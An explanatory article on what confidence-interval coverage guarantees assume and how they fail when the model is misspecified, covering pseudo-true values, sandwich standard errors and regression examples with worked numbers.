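# Confidence intervals when the model is wrong: what coverage guarantees assume, how they fail, and why machine-learning models are hard to check

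## What a confidence interval promises, and on what condition

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a drug or the share of voters who favour a candidate. Jerzy Neyman, a statistician then at University College London, set out the general theory in 1937, and many scientific journals now require authors to report such intervals. Each interval comes with a percentage, usually 95%, that describes how often, over many samples, the method produces a range that contains the true value. The percentage follows mathematically from an assumption about how the data arose, and if that assumption is false, the percentage can be wrong by a little or a lot.

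### From a sample to an interval

Suppose a bakery wants to know the average weight of all its loaves. It weighs 100 of them and finds a mean of 800 grams and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single loaf's weight from the mean) of 20 grams. The 800 grams is an estimate of the average for all the loaves, and another 100 loaves would have given a slightly different one. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For the mean of n independent measurements, it equals the standard deviation of a single measurement divided by the square root of n, which here is 20/√100, or 2 grams.

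Means of 100 loaves follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true mean, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So in 95% of samples, the sample mean is within 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 grams of the true mean, and an interval extending 3.9 grams either side of the sample mean contains the true mean. The bakery therefore reports 800 ± 3.9 grams, or about 796 to 804 grams, as its 95% confidence interval.

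### Neyman's definition

Statisticians were publishing estimates with a "plus or minus" attached before they had a general theory of what the range meant. Neyman (1937) supplied one in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. He asked for two functions of the data, a lower limit and an upper limit, that would enclose the true value with a probability fixed in advance, such as 0.99. He also required this probability to hold whatever the true value is, and whatever values the other unknowns in the problem take. This requirement is strict because the analyst does not know the true value, and a method that worked only for some values would give her no guarantee.

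Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, writes the condition in modern notation. C is a 100 × (1 − α)% confidence interval for T(θ) if

P_θ(T(θ) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α for every θ in Θ.

θ is a complete description of one way the data could have arisen, including features of no interest in themselves, such as the spread of the noise. Θ is the set of descriptions the analyst allows. T(θ) is the target, the real-world quantity she wants to know. C is the interval, which changes from sample to sample, and P_θ is the probability over samples when θ is the truth. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. If the bakery assumes that loaf weights follow a normal distribution, θ is a mean and a standard deviation, Θ contains every such pair, and T(θ) is the mean.

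The left-hand side of the inequality is the coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target quantity. The stated 95% is the nominal coverage. The words "for every θ in Θ" limit the guarantee to distributions in the model. If the data come from a distribution that no θ in Θ describes, the inequality does not apply, and the actual coverage may be 94% or 9%. Neyman's instructions to the practical statistician hold "whenever he is certain that the form of the probability law" is the one used in the calculation, and he repeats this restriction in a footnote to his claim about long-run frequencies.

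One of Neyman's examples estimates an unknown θ from two observations, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. Suppose buses leave exactly θ minutes apart and a traveller who doesn't know the timetable arrives at random, so her wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to θ. She waits 4 minutes one day and 9 minutes another. The interval for θ runs from the longer wait, 9 minutes, to the longer wait divided by 0.224, about 40 minutes. The gap between buses can't be shorter than the longer wait, so the interval misses θ only when the longer wait is below 0.224 × θ. For that to happen, both waits must fall in the bottom 22.4% of the gap, which has probability 0.224 × 0.224, or 5%. The coverage is therefore 95% whatever the value of θ, provided the waits are independent and evenly spread between 0 and θ.

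The long run can consist of many different experiments. Neyman imagined a statistician who deals with a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown quantity and probability law. If he computes a valid 99% interval for each, about 99% of the intervals will contain the true value.

Once the traveller has written down "9 to 40 minutes", the 95% no longer applies to that range. The gap between buses is a fixed number, which is either in the range or not. Neyman compared this to a casino owner who knows how often the bank wins over many games, but who cannot tell how the gamblers have bet from seeing where the ball stopped. One statistics professor, writing in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, finds the meaning of an interval with actual numbers in it "impossible to describe". *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* suggests "coverage procedure" as a more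 accurate name than "confidence interval".

Few users interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false, including the statement that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, but only about 2% of respondents marked all six false. Experienced respondents did no better than beginners. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, though surveys with different questions also find high error rates.

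### Two other kinds of interval

Anyone who does want to say "there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range" needs a Bayesian credible interval. This kind of interval puts a probability distribution on the unknown itself, and so it needs a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came in. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out, the prior comes on top of the assumptions behind a confidence interval, so a credible interval is no refuge from a wrong model. Neyman thought the Bayesian solution usable only in exceptional cases, since the unknown is usually a constant and, where it does vary, its prior law is usually unknown. (Harold Jeffreys, whose rival theory of probability does permit such calculations, communicated Neyman's paper to the Royal Society all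 the same.)

A prediction interval concerns new observations, whereas a confidence interval concerns a fixed feature of the population. In *Prediction Limits*, the US standards institute NIST gives the usual formula: the mean of m new observations should fall within t × s × √(1/n + 1/m) of the old sample mean, where s is the sample's standard deviation and t is a multiplier slightly above 1.96. For a single new loaf, m is 1 and the bakery's interval runs from about 760 to 840 grams, ten times as wide as its confidence interval. Weighing more loaves would barely narrow the prediction interval, because it shrinks 1/n but doesn't change 1/m.

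In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues concluded from three randomised experiments that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. A related mistake is to expect a 95% confidence interval to contain 95% of future estimates. Both the original estimate and the new one have sampling error, so the difference between two equally precise estimates has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. Greenland and colleagues put the chance that the first interval contains the second estimate at 83%.

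The two intervals also depend on the model to different degrees. The mean weight of 100 loaves is close to normally distributed for almost any distribution of loaf weights, by the central limit theorem. The weight of a single loaf follows the original distribution, whatever its shape, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute warns its statistics students that no amount of data will fix a normal-theory prediction interval if the population is not normal.

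### What "the model" means

Each θ in Θ corresponds to a probability distribution for the data, and statisticians call the set of those distributions the model class. Examples are all normal distributions and all distributions spread evenly from 0 to some θ. The class of all distributions with a finite variance is much larger, and the bakery's interval for the mean requires only that the data come from a distribution in that class, as long as the measurements are independent and the sample is large. Most intervals need stronger assumptions.

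In machine learning the same term usually means a set of functions that a learning algorithm can return, such as all straight lines or everything a particular neural network can compute as its adjustable weights vary. *Are all models wrong?* (2025) formalizes this with a loss ℓ(f, Z), which scores how badly the function f does on the data point Z. The risk of f is its average loss over the whole population, R(f) = E[ℓ(f, Z)], and the risk of the class F is the lowest risk that its functions can reach or approach. These definitions don't need to mention noise, because the aim is only to find a function that predicts well.

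A confidence interval also requires an assumption about the noise. A line that relates children's heights to their ages gives one height for each age, but it doesn't describe how widely real children's heights scatter around it. It becomes a statistical model when the analyst adds, for instance, that the scatter is normal and equally wide at every age. Anyone who attaches a confidence interval to a learned function has therefore chosen both a set of functions and a description of the noise, and either can be wrong.

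A model is correctly specified if it contains the true data-generating process, and misspecified if it does not. For a set of functions judged by squared error, correct specification means that the set contains the function that gives the true average outcome at each value of the inputs. Even this function can have nonzero risk, because outcomes can vary at the same inputs, as height does among children of the same age.

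### Two ways of being wrong

Armstrong calls a model misspecified in either of two situations. In the first, the data do not follow the distribution P_θ for any θ in Θ. For example, buses that bunch together in traffic produce many short waits and a few very long ones, and a model that spreads waits evenly cannot match that pattern for any θ. The analyst can still run the calculation, and with enough data the estimate will approach the pseudo-true value, which is the θ that fits best.

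In the other situation, the class contains the distribution of the data, but the analyst misinterprets the parameter. Suppose the buses run every 20 minutes and the traveller, unknown to the analyst, checks an app and always arrives at a random moment in the last 10 minutes before a bus. Her waits are then spread evenly from 0 to 10 minutes. That distribution belongs to the class, with θ equal to 10, so no amount of waiting-time data would reveal the mistake. With two waits, the interval contains 10 in 95% of samples, but it contains 20, the gap the analyst wants to know, in 80%. With five waits, it never contains 20.

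In research, confidence intervals are commonly reported for regression coefficients. A regression describes an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, and the coefficients are the weights. Suppose exam scores rise by two points for each weekly hour of private tutoring, in a straight line with well-behaved noise. The confidence interval around the two points is then valid for the average difference in scores between pupils whose tutoring differs by an hour. To interpret it as the effect of an extra hour, the analyst must also assume that tutoring is as good as random among pupils who are alike in the other recorded variables. That assumption fails if richer parents buy both tutoring and quieter homes and the data do not record wealth, even though the line still fits.

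In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) make the distinction precise. They define an econometric model as a set of pairs, each containing a value of the target and a data distribution that could accompany it. The statistical model is the set of distributions in those pairs. A model is statistically misspecified when it omits the true distribution, and econometrically misspecified when it omits the true pair. Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, because a missing distribution cannot appear in any pair, but the reverse does not hold.

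They construct an example to prove it. Each person's response to a treatment follows their own straight line as the dose increases. The analyst believes the doses were random, but among people with the same baseline, everyone in the more responsive half received a dose of zero. The data for those people show only their baselines, which look like everyone else's. The data are therefore exactly what a properly randomised trial would produce in a population of weak responders, and the regression returns the average response of the weaker half. The model passes every check these data allow, but its estimate is too low for the whole population.

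### What a routine interval takes for granted

Greenland and colleagues write that every method of statistical inference depends on a web of assumptions, many of which go unstated because analysts present the model in such compressed form. For economics, *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) lists restrictions such as linearity, a particular distribution for the error terms, the same response to treatment in everyone, no hidden causes of both treatment and outcome, and no effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome.

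Independence is the easiest condition to break without noticing. If the bakery's 100 loaves came from four batches of dough, and a wet batch makes all its loaves heavy, the 100 weights contain less information than 100 independent weights would. In the extreme case where loaves from the same batch weigh exactly the same, the bakery effectively has four measurements, and the standard error is 10 grams, five times what the formula gave.

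When an analysis relates one variable to another, the shape of the curve it assumes matters. A car's fuel use per kilometre falls as the car speeds up from a crawl, reaches a minimum, and rises again at motorway speeds. A straight line fitted to data from the whole range may be nearly flat, and with enough data the confidence interval for its slope will be narrow and close to zero, even though speed has a large effect on fuel use.

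The model also assumes a form for the noise. The simplest regression formulas assume that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere, but spending on holidays varies by a few hundred euros among poor households and by many thousands among rich ones. A wrong curve can be hard to tell from a wrong noise distribution. In a logit model, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, either can leave the model unable to match the observed proportions.

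An interval is also usually meant to be used after the data are collected, which requires the population to stay the same. Even a flawless poll of opinion in March can be a poor guide to an election in November. Armstrong's simplest example of a model that goes beyond the data at hand is one that assumes only that the same process will keep generating observations.

The last assumption is that the analyst did not choose which interval to report based on the results. If a baker weighs loaves from six ovens and reports only the oven with the most flattering interval, the calculation is correct, but the interval's coverage is not 95%, because the 95% applies to a procedure without that selection. Greenland and colleagues count the absence of such selection among the model's assumptions, alongside random sampling. They also note that even so-called non-parametric methods, which do not assume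 a particular distribution, depend on random sampling or randomisation.

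## What a wrong model estimates

As data accumulate, the estimate from a misspecified model approaches the pseudo-true value, which is the parameter value at which the model fits best. An interval can cover that value at exactly its stated rate and still miss the quantity the analyst wants to know.

### The closest member of the class

Most parametric models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked what this method does when the model does not include the true distribution. He credited the basic answer to Robert Berk and Peter Huber, who worked on it separately in the 1960s. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed White's later book on the subject, summarizes the idea as giving up convergence to the truth and asking only for convergence to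 the best approximation to it.

"Best" here means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution and f is a distribution in the model, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = E_g[log(g(X)/f(X))],

where E_g is the average over data drawn from g. The ratio g(X)/f(X) is how many times more probable an observation is under the truth than under the model. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². If the bakery's loaves really average 800 grams with a standard deviation of 20, and a model has them averaging 810, the divergence is 100/800, or 0.125 per loaf. Over 100 loaves the logarithms add up to about 12.5, so the sample is typically some 270,000 times more probable under the truth than under the model.

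The lecture notes in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the limit in a few lines. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ with the highest average value of log f(X|θ) in the sample. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches E_g[log f(X|θ)], which equals

E_g[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ).

The first term doesn't involve θ, so the θ that makes the whole expression largest is the one that makes the divergence smallest.

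How much the closest member gets right depends on the class. The exponential distribution, for example, suits things that fail at random and never wear out. Its maximum likelihood estimate depends only on the sample mean, so the closest exponential always has the same mean as the true distribution. If a factory's light bulbs all last between 900 and 1,100 hours and average 1,000, the fitted exponential also averages 1,000 hours, but under it 39% of bulbs fail within 500 hours and 14% last more than 2,000. The factory would get the right average lifetime from this model, but if it used the model to price a 500-hour guarantee, it would budget for 39% of bulbs to be returned when none would fail that early.

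The bus traveller does worse. Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, and she fits the model in which waits are evenly spread between 0 and θ. The pseudo-true value is 18, because any smaller θ makes some real waits impossible, which gives an infinite divergence, and any larger θ increases the divergence by assigning probability to waits that never happen. She takes θ to be the usual gap between buses, but the average gap is 10 minutes.

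### A line through a curve

Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is the same as maximum likelihood if the noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere. With enough data, the fitted line approaches the best linear predictor, the line a + bX with the smallest average squared error E[(Y − a − bX)²] in the population. This line exists for almost any population, even if the true relationship isn't straight. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that it is also the line closest to the curve of the average Y at each X, so noise in Y around that curve doesn't affect which line is best.

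The distribution of X does. Suppose y = x² exactly, with no noise, and the values of x are evenly spread between 0 and c. The best slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is

E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = c³/4 − (c/2)(c²/3) = c³/12,

and the variance is c²/12, so the slope is c. With x between 0 and 1 the best slope is 1, and with x between 0 and 2 it is 2. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works out two more cases for the same curve. With x between −1 and 1 the best line is flat, and with x between −1 and 0 it slopes downwards, at −1.

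A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. By a driving-school rule of thumb, the distance in metres is the square of a tenth of the speed in kilometres per hour, so a car doing 50 needs 25 metres and a car doing 100 needs 100. Suppose one laboratory tests cars at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 50, another does the same from 0 to 100, and each fits a straight line. The first finds that an extra kilometre per hour adds half a metre, and the second finds that it adds a whole metre. After enough tests, both report narrow intervals for the slope that don't overlap, and each interval covers its own pseudo-true value.

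Buja and colleagues prove that the best slope depends on the distribution of X if and only if the curve of true averages is not a straight line. They point out that two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore seem to contradict each other when they don't. This may be one reason that researchers who pool many studies often see estimates vary from one to the next. A reader can compare the ranges when there is one input, but studies with several inputs may differ in how the inputs vary together, and the reader has almost no way to find this out if the studies publish only a summary of each input separately. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression model as misspecified if its parameters change when the inputs are distributed differently.

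The model's error also depends on the range of speeds tested. If a third laboratory tests only between 90 and 110 kilometres per hour, the best line is never wrong by more than 0.7 metres, on distances of around 100 metres. For practical purposes its model is fine within that range, but it shouldn't be used for much lower speeds, such as when setting a speed limit outside a school.

### An interval for the pseudo-true value

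One defence of routine 95% intervals is that they are valid whether or not the model is right, because the estimate converges to the pseudo-true value and, with a suitable standard error, the interval contains that value in 95% of samples.

The claim about convergence holds under mild conditions. The data must be something like independent draws from one population, and a single θ must be closer to the truth than any other. If two are equally close, the estimate can keep switching between them however large the sample becomes. The claim about coverage also holds if the sample is large and the analyst replaces the usual standard error, which assumes the model describes the noise correctly, with a sandwich standard error, which doesn't.

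Neyman's definition requires the interval to contain the target, so an interval that reliably contains some other number meets it only if that number equals the target. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true parameter "the actual target of the fitting procedure", but warns that using it can be dangerous if the scientific parameter was something else. In a 2006 passage that Buja and colleagues quote, the statistician David Freedman wrote that he could not see why applied researchers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

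Economists who developed the theory of these intervals largely concede the point. Andrews and colleagues collect their remarks in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. White wrote that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Bruce Hansen and Seojeong Lee wrote that pseudo-true values are difficult to interpret economically, so valid inference about them is of limited interest.

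With more data, the interval narrows around the pseudo-true value, but that value stays the same distance from the target, so the interval eventually excludes the target.

Armstrong gives an example in which the target is zero and the pseudo-true value is not. It uses a regression discontinuity design, a common way to estimate the effect of something people receive when they pass a threshold. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores above 70 in an exam. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so if later earnings jump at 70, the scholarship is the likely cause. Analysts often estimate the jump by fitting one straight line to the applicants below the threshold and another to those above, and measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold.

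Armstrong simulated data in which the true curve passes smoothly through the threshold, so the effect is zero. The estimated effect was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.58. The estimate is about four standard errors from zero and large compared with the overall variation in the outcome. Such an error can arise when outcomes rise steeply near the threshold and level off further away. Lines fitted to everyone on each side are then too flat to follow the rise, so the line below the threshold ends too low and the line above it starts too high.

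The interval may well contain the pseudo-true value, which is the gap between the two best-fitting lines in the whole population. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.05 while the estimate stayed near 0.39, so the false effect would be about twice as many standard errors from zero. In a companion simulation where straight lines were correct and the effect was real, the same method also found a positive effect. A reader shown only the two estimates and their standard errors would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

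### Good predictions and wrong parameters

A model can predict well over the range of data it was fitted to and still be far wrong outside it. For speeds from 0 to 50, the braking line accounts for 94% of the variation in braking distance and is never off by more than about 4 metres. For a car doing 100, it gives 46 metres instead of 100.

*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, also uses a line fitted to a quadratic curve, and distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting. A model overfits when it has too little data for its complexity and fits the noise. More data solves that problem. The braking line has only two parameters, and a million tests at 50 kilometres per hour or below would not make it more accurate at 100. If a model is correctly specified, choosing the parameters that predict best leads to the true ones, given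 enough data. If it is misspecified, the parameters that predict best differ from one situation to another, and it isn't clear what the "correct" parameters would be.

Steinhardt argues that a similar problem affects quantities that do have a true value but that nobody observes. Suppose a shop fits a model that infers customers' drink preferences from what they buy. People buy more cold drinks on hot days, but the shop doesn't record the temperature. The model may then tie the preference for cold drinks to something that goes with hot weather, such as buying sunscreen. It may also represent everyone's preferences as more uncertain than they are, or as more nearly equal, so that random noise can account for the switches between hot and cold drinks. Any of these can fit the sales records well, even though the variable called "preference" doesn't match what customers want. In the sunscreen case,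 giving away sunscreen in January would not sell more cola.

Steinhardt also gives the example of timber auctions, where the stakes are higher. To predict how firms would bid under new auction rules, the designer has to know what the timber is worth to them, and a model that predicts bids well under the old rules may get that value wrong. Steinhardt is mainly interested in AI systems that would face the same difficulty as the shop because they would learn human values by watching human behaviour. An example is a car that infers what a good driver cares about from how she drives.

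Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard, under which parameters are good if they predict well across many situations, including the one that would result from the action being considered. The braking line for speeds up to 50 fails this standard because it predicts poorly at motorway speeds. He acknowledges that the standard is hard to apply because the data usually come from only one of those situations.

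### Pseudo-true values that mean something

Buja and colleagues answer Freedman that the slope of the best line is not intrinsically the wrong parameter, but that it needs a new interpretation when the true relationship is curved. For any curve, they interpret the least-squares slope as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining each pair of data points. Each pair is weighted by the squared distance between its x values.

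For y = x², the slope between the points at x and x′ is x + x′. If all the x values are positive, as speeds are, all these slopes are positive and so is their average. The line then correctly shows that faster cars need longer to stop, whatever range of speeds the laboratory tested. If the x values lie evenly on both sides of zero, the positive and negative slopes cancel, and the line is flat even though y depends strongly on x.

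Buja and colleagues apply the idea to a regression of homelessness across 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, where the slope for vacant property is 4.6. Across actual pairs of tracts, adjusted for the other variables, the difference in homelessness per percentage point of difference in vacancy averages 4.6. This is true even if the relationship is curved. The textbook reading is that a tract with one percentage point more vacant property has on average 4.6 more homeless people than a tract with the same values of all the other variables. That reading assumes that the straight-line model is correct, and such pairs of tracts may not exist. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) argues that researchers should always treat models as best approximations rather than as correct.

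That makes the slope a fair summary of the data, but a policymaker usually wants to know the effect of an action. The most useful results for this purpose connect a pseudo-true value to real effects. Armstrong discusses an influential one, which Joshua Angrist published in 1998. Suppose a job course is open to equal numbers of people under and over 30. Half of the younger group take it, and it raises their pay by €200 a month. A tenth of the older group take it, and it raises their pay by €40 a month. Within each group, chance decides who takes the course. An analyst regresses pay on course attendance and age group, wrongly assuming that the course has the same effect on everyone.

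The coefficient is a weighted average of the two real effects. Each group's weight is proportional to its size times p(1 − p), where p is the share who took the course. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the younger group and 0.09 for the older, so the coefficient is about €158. It lies between the two effects, so it is positive whenever both of them are. It is higher than the average effect of the course over everyone, which is €120, because the regression gives more weight to the younger group, where attendance varied more.

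This result still requires the regression to describe correctly either how pay varies with age among people who don't take the course or how attendance varies with age. With two age groups it does so automatically, because each group gets its own level. If the analyst enters age in years as a straight line and both relationships are curved, the coefficient may no longer be a weighted average of the effects. Armstrong concludes that a pseudo-true value can mislead without an explicit argument tying it to the quantity of interest, and nobody could give such an argument in his simulated discontinuity.

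### When to act on a pseudo-true value

Andrews and colleagues ask what a decision-maker should do without such an argument. Suppose a government wants to know how much an extra year of education raises earnings, in order to set a subsidy. Economists often study this with instruments, which are circumstances that affect how long people stay in school but affect their earnings in no other way. Candidates include distance from the nearest college, tuition fees and the legal school-leaving age. Suppose these three instruments are equally strong, there is enough data to eliminate sampling error, and the estimates are 6%, 8% and 13%.

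If the model were right and the effect were the same for everyone, the three numbers would be equal. They aren't, so the model is wrong. If the three instruments get equal weight, the pseudo-true value is the average of the three numbers, 9%, because the average has the smallest total squared distance from them. Each number equals the true effect plus an error, and we can't learn the size of the errors from the data. They are −3, −1 and +4 percentage points if the true effect is 9%, but +1, +3 and +8 if it is 5%.

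Andrews and colleagues give the decision-maker a prior distribution for the true effect and for the errors, as in any Bayesian analysis. They focus on priors in which only the overall size of the errors matters. Errors of +5, +5 and +5 are then as plausible as errors of +7, −5 and −1, because the squares in each set add up to 75. With such a prior, the data affect her conclusions only through the total squared distance of the estimates from each possible effect. Even with unlimited data, she is usually left with a range of plausible effects.

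Her beliefs converge on the pseudo-true value, 9%, if she was sure beforehand that the errors were vanishingly small and that much larger ones were extremely unlikely. The estimates of 6%, 8% and 13% are too far apart for the errors to be that small, so to stay with 9% she has to keep believing that the errors are as small as the estimates allow.

This reasoning fails if she has even a slight doubt that the errors are tiny. Suppose she gives 99.9% of her prior weight to tiny errors and 0.1% to a prior that allows errors of any size. Once the instruments disagree, tiny errors become so implausible that nearly all the weight shifts to the second prior. In the limit, her beliefs are the same as if she had never believed in tiny errors. Andrews and colleagues prove that this happens however small the doubt is, as long as the estimates disagree. Her conclusions also depend on how likely she thinks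 extreme errors are. If she thinks large errors are unusual but not extremely so, her beliefs stay spread out around 9%, and the spread grows with the disagreement between the instruments. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian case for relying on the pseudo-true value carries limited weight.

They propose an interval that is centred on the pseudo-true value but has a width that reflects the disagreement:

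pseudo-true value ± t × σ × √(J/(k − p)).

J is the total squared distance of the estimates from the pseudo-true value, k is the number of conditions the model imposes, and p is the number of unknown parameters. σ depends on how strongly the conditions bear on the parameter, and t comes from the t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. In the example, J is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, k is 3, p is 1, σ is 1/√3 and t is 4.3. The interval is 9% ± 9 points, or about 0% to 18%. This is the textbook interval for the mean of three measurements, with disagreement between instruments in place of random noise. If the estimates had been 8%, 9% and 10%, the interval would have run from 6.5% to 11.5%.

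The analyst doesn't have to say in advance how wrong the model might be. A common alternative is to assume a limit on the total size of the errors and report every effect that is consistent with it. Andrews and colleagues show that this can behave strangely. The more the instruments disagree, the more of the permitted error the disagreement uses up, so the reported range gets narrower as the evidence against the model gets stronger. (Bias-aware intervals, which add an assumed maximum bias to the usual margin, can avoid this by keeping a fixed width.)

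The interval's 95% guarantee is weaker than Neyman's, which holds for every possible true value. This one holds only on average over the decision-maker's prior. Before seeing the data, anyone with a prior of the required kind would give the interval a 95% chance of containing the true effect. In any particular case with unlimited data, the interval is the same in every sample, so it either always contains the effect or never does.

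The guarantee therefore holds only if errors are as likely to point in one direction as another. Suppose that colleges, low fees and later school-leaving ages are all more common in prosperous regions, where people earn more anyway. All three estimates would then be too high. If each were exactly 5 points too high, they would agree, so J would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single number 5 points above the truth. With only one instrument, there is no second estimate to compare, and the formula gives no interval.

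## How coverage is lost: intervals of the wrong width or in the wrong place

A 95% interval from a wrong model can miss its target too often for two reasons. It may have the wrong width, because the standard error misstates how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. It may also be in the wrong place, because the estimate converges on a pseudo-true value that differs from the target. The sandwich standard error is the standard correction for the width, but statisticians have no comparable correction for the location.

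### Deriving the sandwich

Suppose an analyst fits a model with one parameter θ by maximum likelihood. The score of an observation x is the derivative of log f(x|θ) with respect to θ. A positive score means a slightly larger θ would make x more probable, and a negative score means a slightly smaller θ would. The pseudo-true value θ* is the value of θ at which the scores average zero over the whole population, and the estimate θ̂ is the value at which they average zero in the sample.

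At θ*, the scores in a sample don't average exactly zero, because a sample never matches the population perfectly. If J is the variance of a single score at θ*, the average of n independent scores has variance J/n. To get from θ* to θ̂, we have to move θ until the sample average reaches zero. Each unit of movement changes the average by about H, where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood at θ*, or −E_g[d² log f(X|θ)/dθ²]. So

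θ̂ − θ* ≈ (average score at θ*)/H.

Dividing a random quantity by H divides its variance by H², so the variance of the estimate is about J/(nH²). When the model has several parameters, H and J are matrices, and the formula becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. The analyst doesn't know θ*, H or J, so she estimates H and J by replacing θ* with θ̂ and averaging over the sample instead of the population. The square root of a parameter's estimated variance is its sandwich standard error, named for the H⁻¹ on either side of J.

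The textbook variance is 1/(nH), with no J in it, and it follows from the sandwich if the model is right. Whatever θ is, the probabilities f(x|θ) add up to 1 over all x, so their derivatives with respect to θ add up to zero. The derivative of f is the score times f, so the score averages zero under f. Differentiating once more gives

E_f[d² log f(X|θ)/dθ²] + E_f[score²] = 0.

If the data come from f at θ*, the first term is −H and the second is J. Then J = H, and H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n simplifies to 1/(nH). If the data come from a different distribution g, H and J are averages over g, so the argument no longer holds and J can be larger or smaller than H.

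### Counts that arrive in bunches

The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of independent events, such as the number of calls to a helpline in a day. Its only parameter is the mean, and its variance equals the mean. Real counts often vary more than that. Suppose the number of faults an electricity company has each day follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, and exactly four households ring about each fault. The number of calls is four times the number of faults, so its mean is 4 × 4 = 16 and its variance is 4² × 4 = 64, which is four times the mean.

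An analyst counts calls for 100 days and fits a Poisson model to them. The score of a day with x calls is x/θ − 1, and the pseudo-true value is 16, the true mean. H is 1/16, and because the daily counts have variance 64, J is 64/16², or 1/4. The model's formula gives a variance of 1/(nH) = 0.16 and a standard error of 0.4 calls. The sandwich formula gives a variance of (1/4) × 16²/100 = 0.64 and a standard error of 0.8, which is correct. The model's standard error is too small because the 1,600 calls came from 400 faults and contain only as much information as those faults.

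The model's 95% interval is therefore about 16 ± 0.8 when it should be 16 ± 1.6. It extends only 0.98 true standard errors either side of the estimate, so if the estimate is normally distributed, the interval covers the true mean 67% of the time. Collecting more days of data doesn't help, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate and the model's stays half the true one. The sandwich variance fixes the problem completely in a large sample. Harmon and Hoff show that for any Poisson model of independent counts, the θs cancel and the sandwich variance is the variance of the observed counts divided by n, which doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption.

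A wrong model can also make an interval too wide. The exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so an analyst who fits it to light bulbs with lifetimes evenly spread between 900 and 1,100 hours would assume a standard deviation of about 1,000 hours, when the real one is 58. Her interval for the average lifetime would be about 17 times as wide as necessary and would practically always contain the true average.

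### Unequal scatter and curved relationships

In regression, the usual formula goes wrong when the scatter around the line isn't the same everywhere. Suppose a survey compares holiday spending in 900 poor households, where the standard deviation is €300, and 100 rich households, where it is €3,000. A regression on a yes-or-no variable for "rich" returns the difference between the two averages. The true standard error of that difference is

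√(3,000²/100 + 300²/900) ≈ €300.

The usual formula pools the scatter of all 1,000 households, most of them poor, and gives a standard error of €104, but the true standard error is €300. An interval based on €104 covers the true difference only about half the time. If the survey had 900 rich households and 100 poor ones, the true standard error would be €104 and the formula would give €300.

The sandwich standard error uses each household's own squared distance from the fitted value instead of pooling them, so it converges to the right answer in both surveys. Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix"*, shows that in this kind of two-group regression the usual and sandwich standard errors can disagree even with unlimited data, although the regression estimates exactly what the analyst wants.

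A curve in the true relationship has a similar effect. In the braking example, stopping distance is an exact function of speed, so there is no noise. The slope of the fitted line still varies between sets of tests because each laboratory happens to test different speeds. Buja and colleagues note that the usual formula leaves out this variation because it treats the speeds as fixed. For speeds spread evenly from zero to any maximum, the usual standard error is a fifth too small, and the nominal 95% interval covers the best-fitting slope 88% of the time. They write that the usual standard error and the one that accounts for this variation can differ by any amount in either direction, and that a diagnostic test can detect large differences.

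### When the sample is small

The sandwich is reliable only in large samples. Harmon and Hoff attribute its errors in smaller samples to three approximations: that the average score follows a normal distribution, that the sample gives the right value of J, and that θ̂ can replace θ*. The third makes the scatter around the estimate always a little too small, because θ̂ fits its own sample better than θ* does.

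When the bakery weighs only 10 loaves and the baker uses the sandwich variance with the multiplier 1.96, the interval's coverage is about 90% rather than 95%, even if the loaf weights are exactly normal. The standard error is slightly too low on average. It also varies from sample to sample, and samples that give a low value produce short intervals that often miss the true mean.

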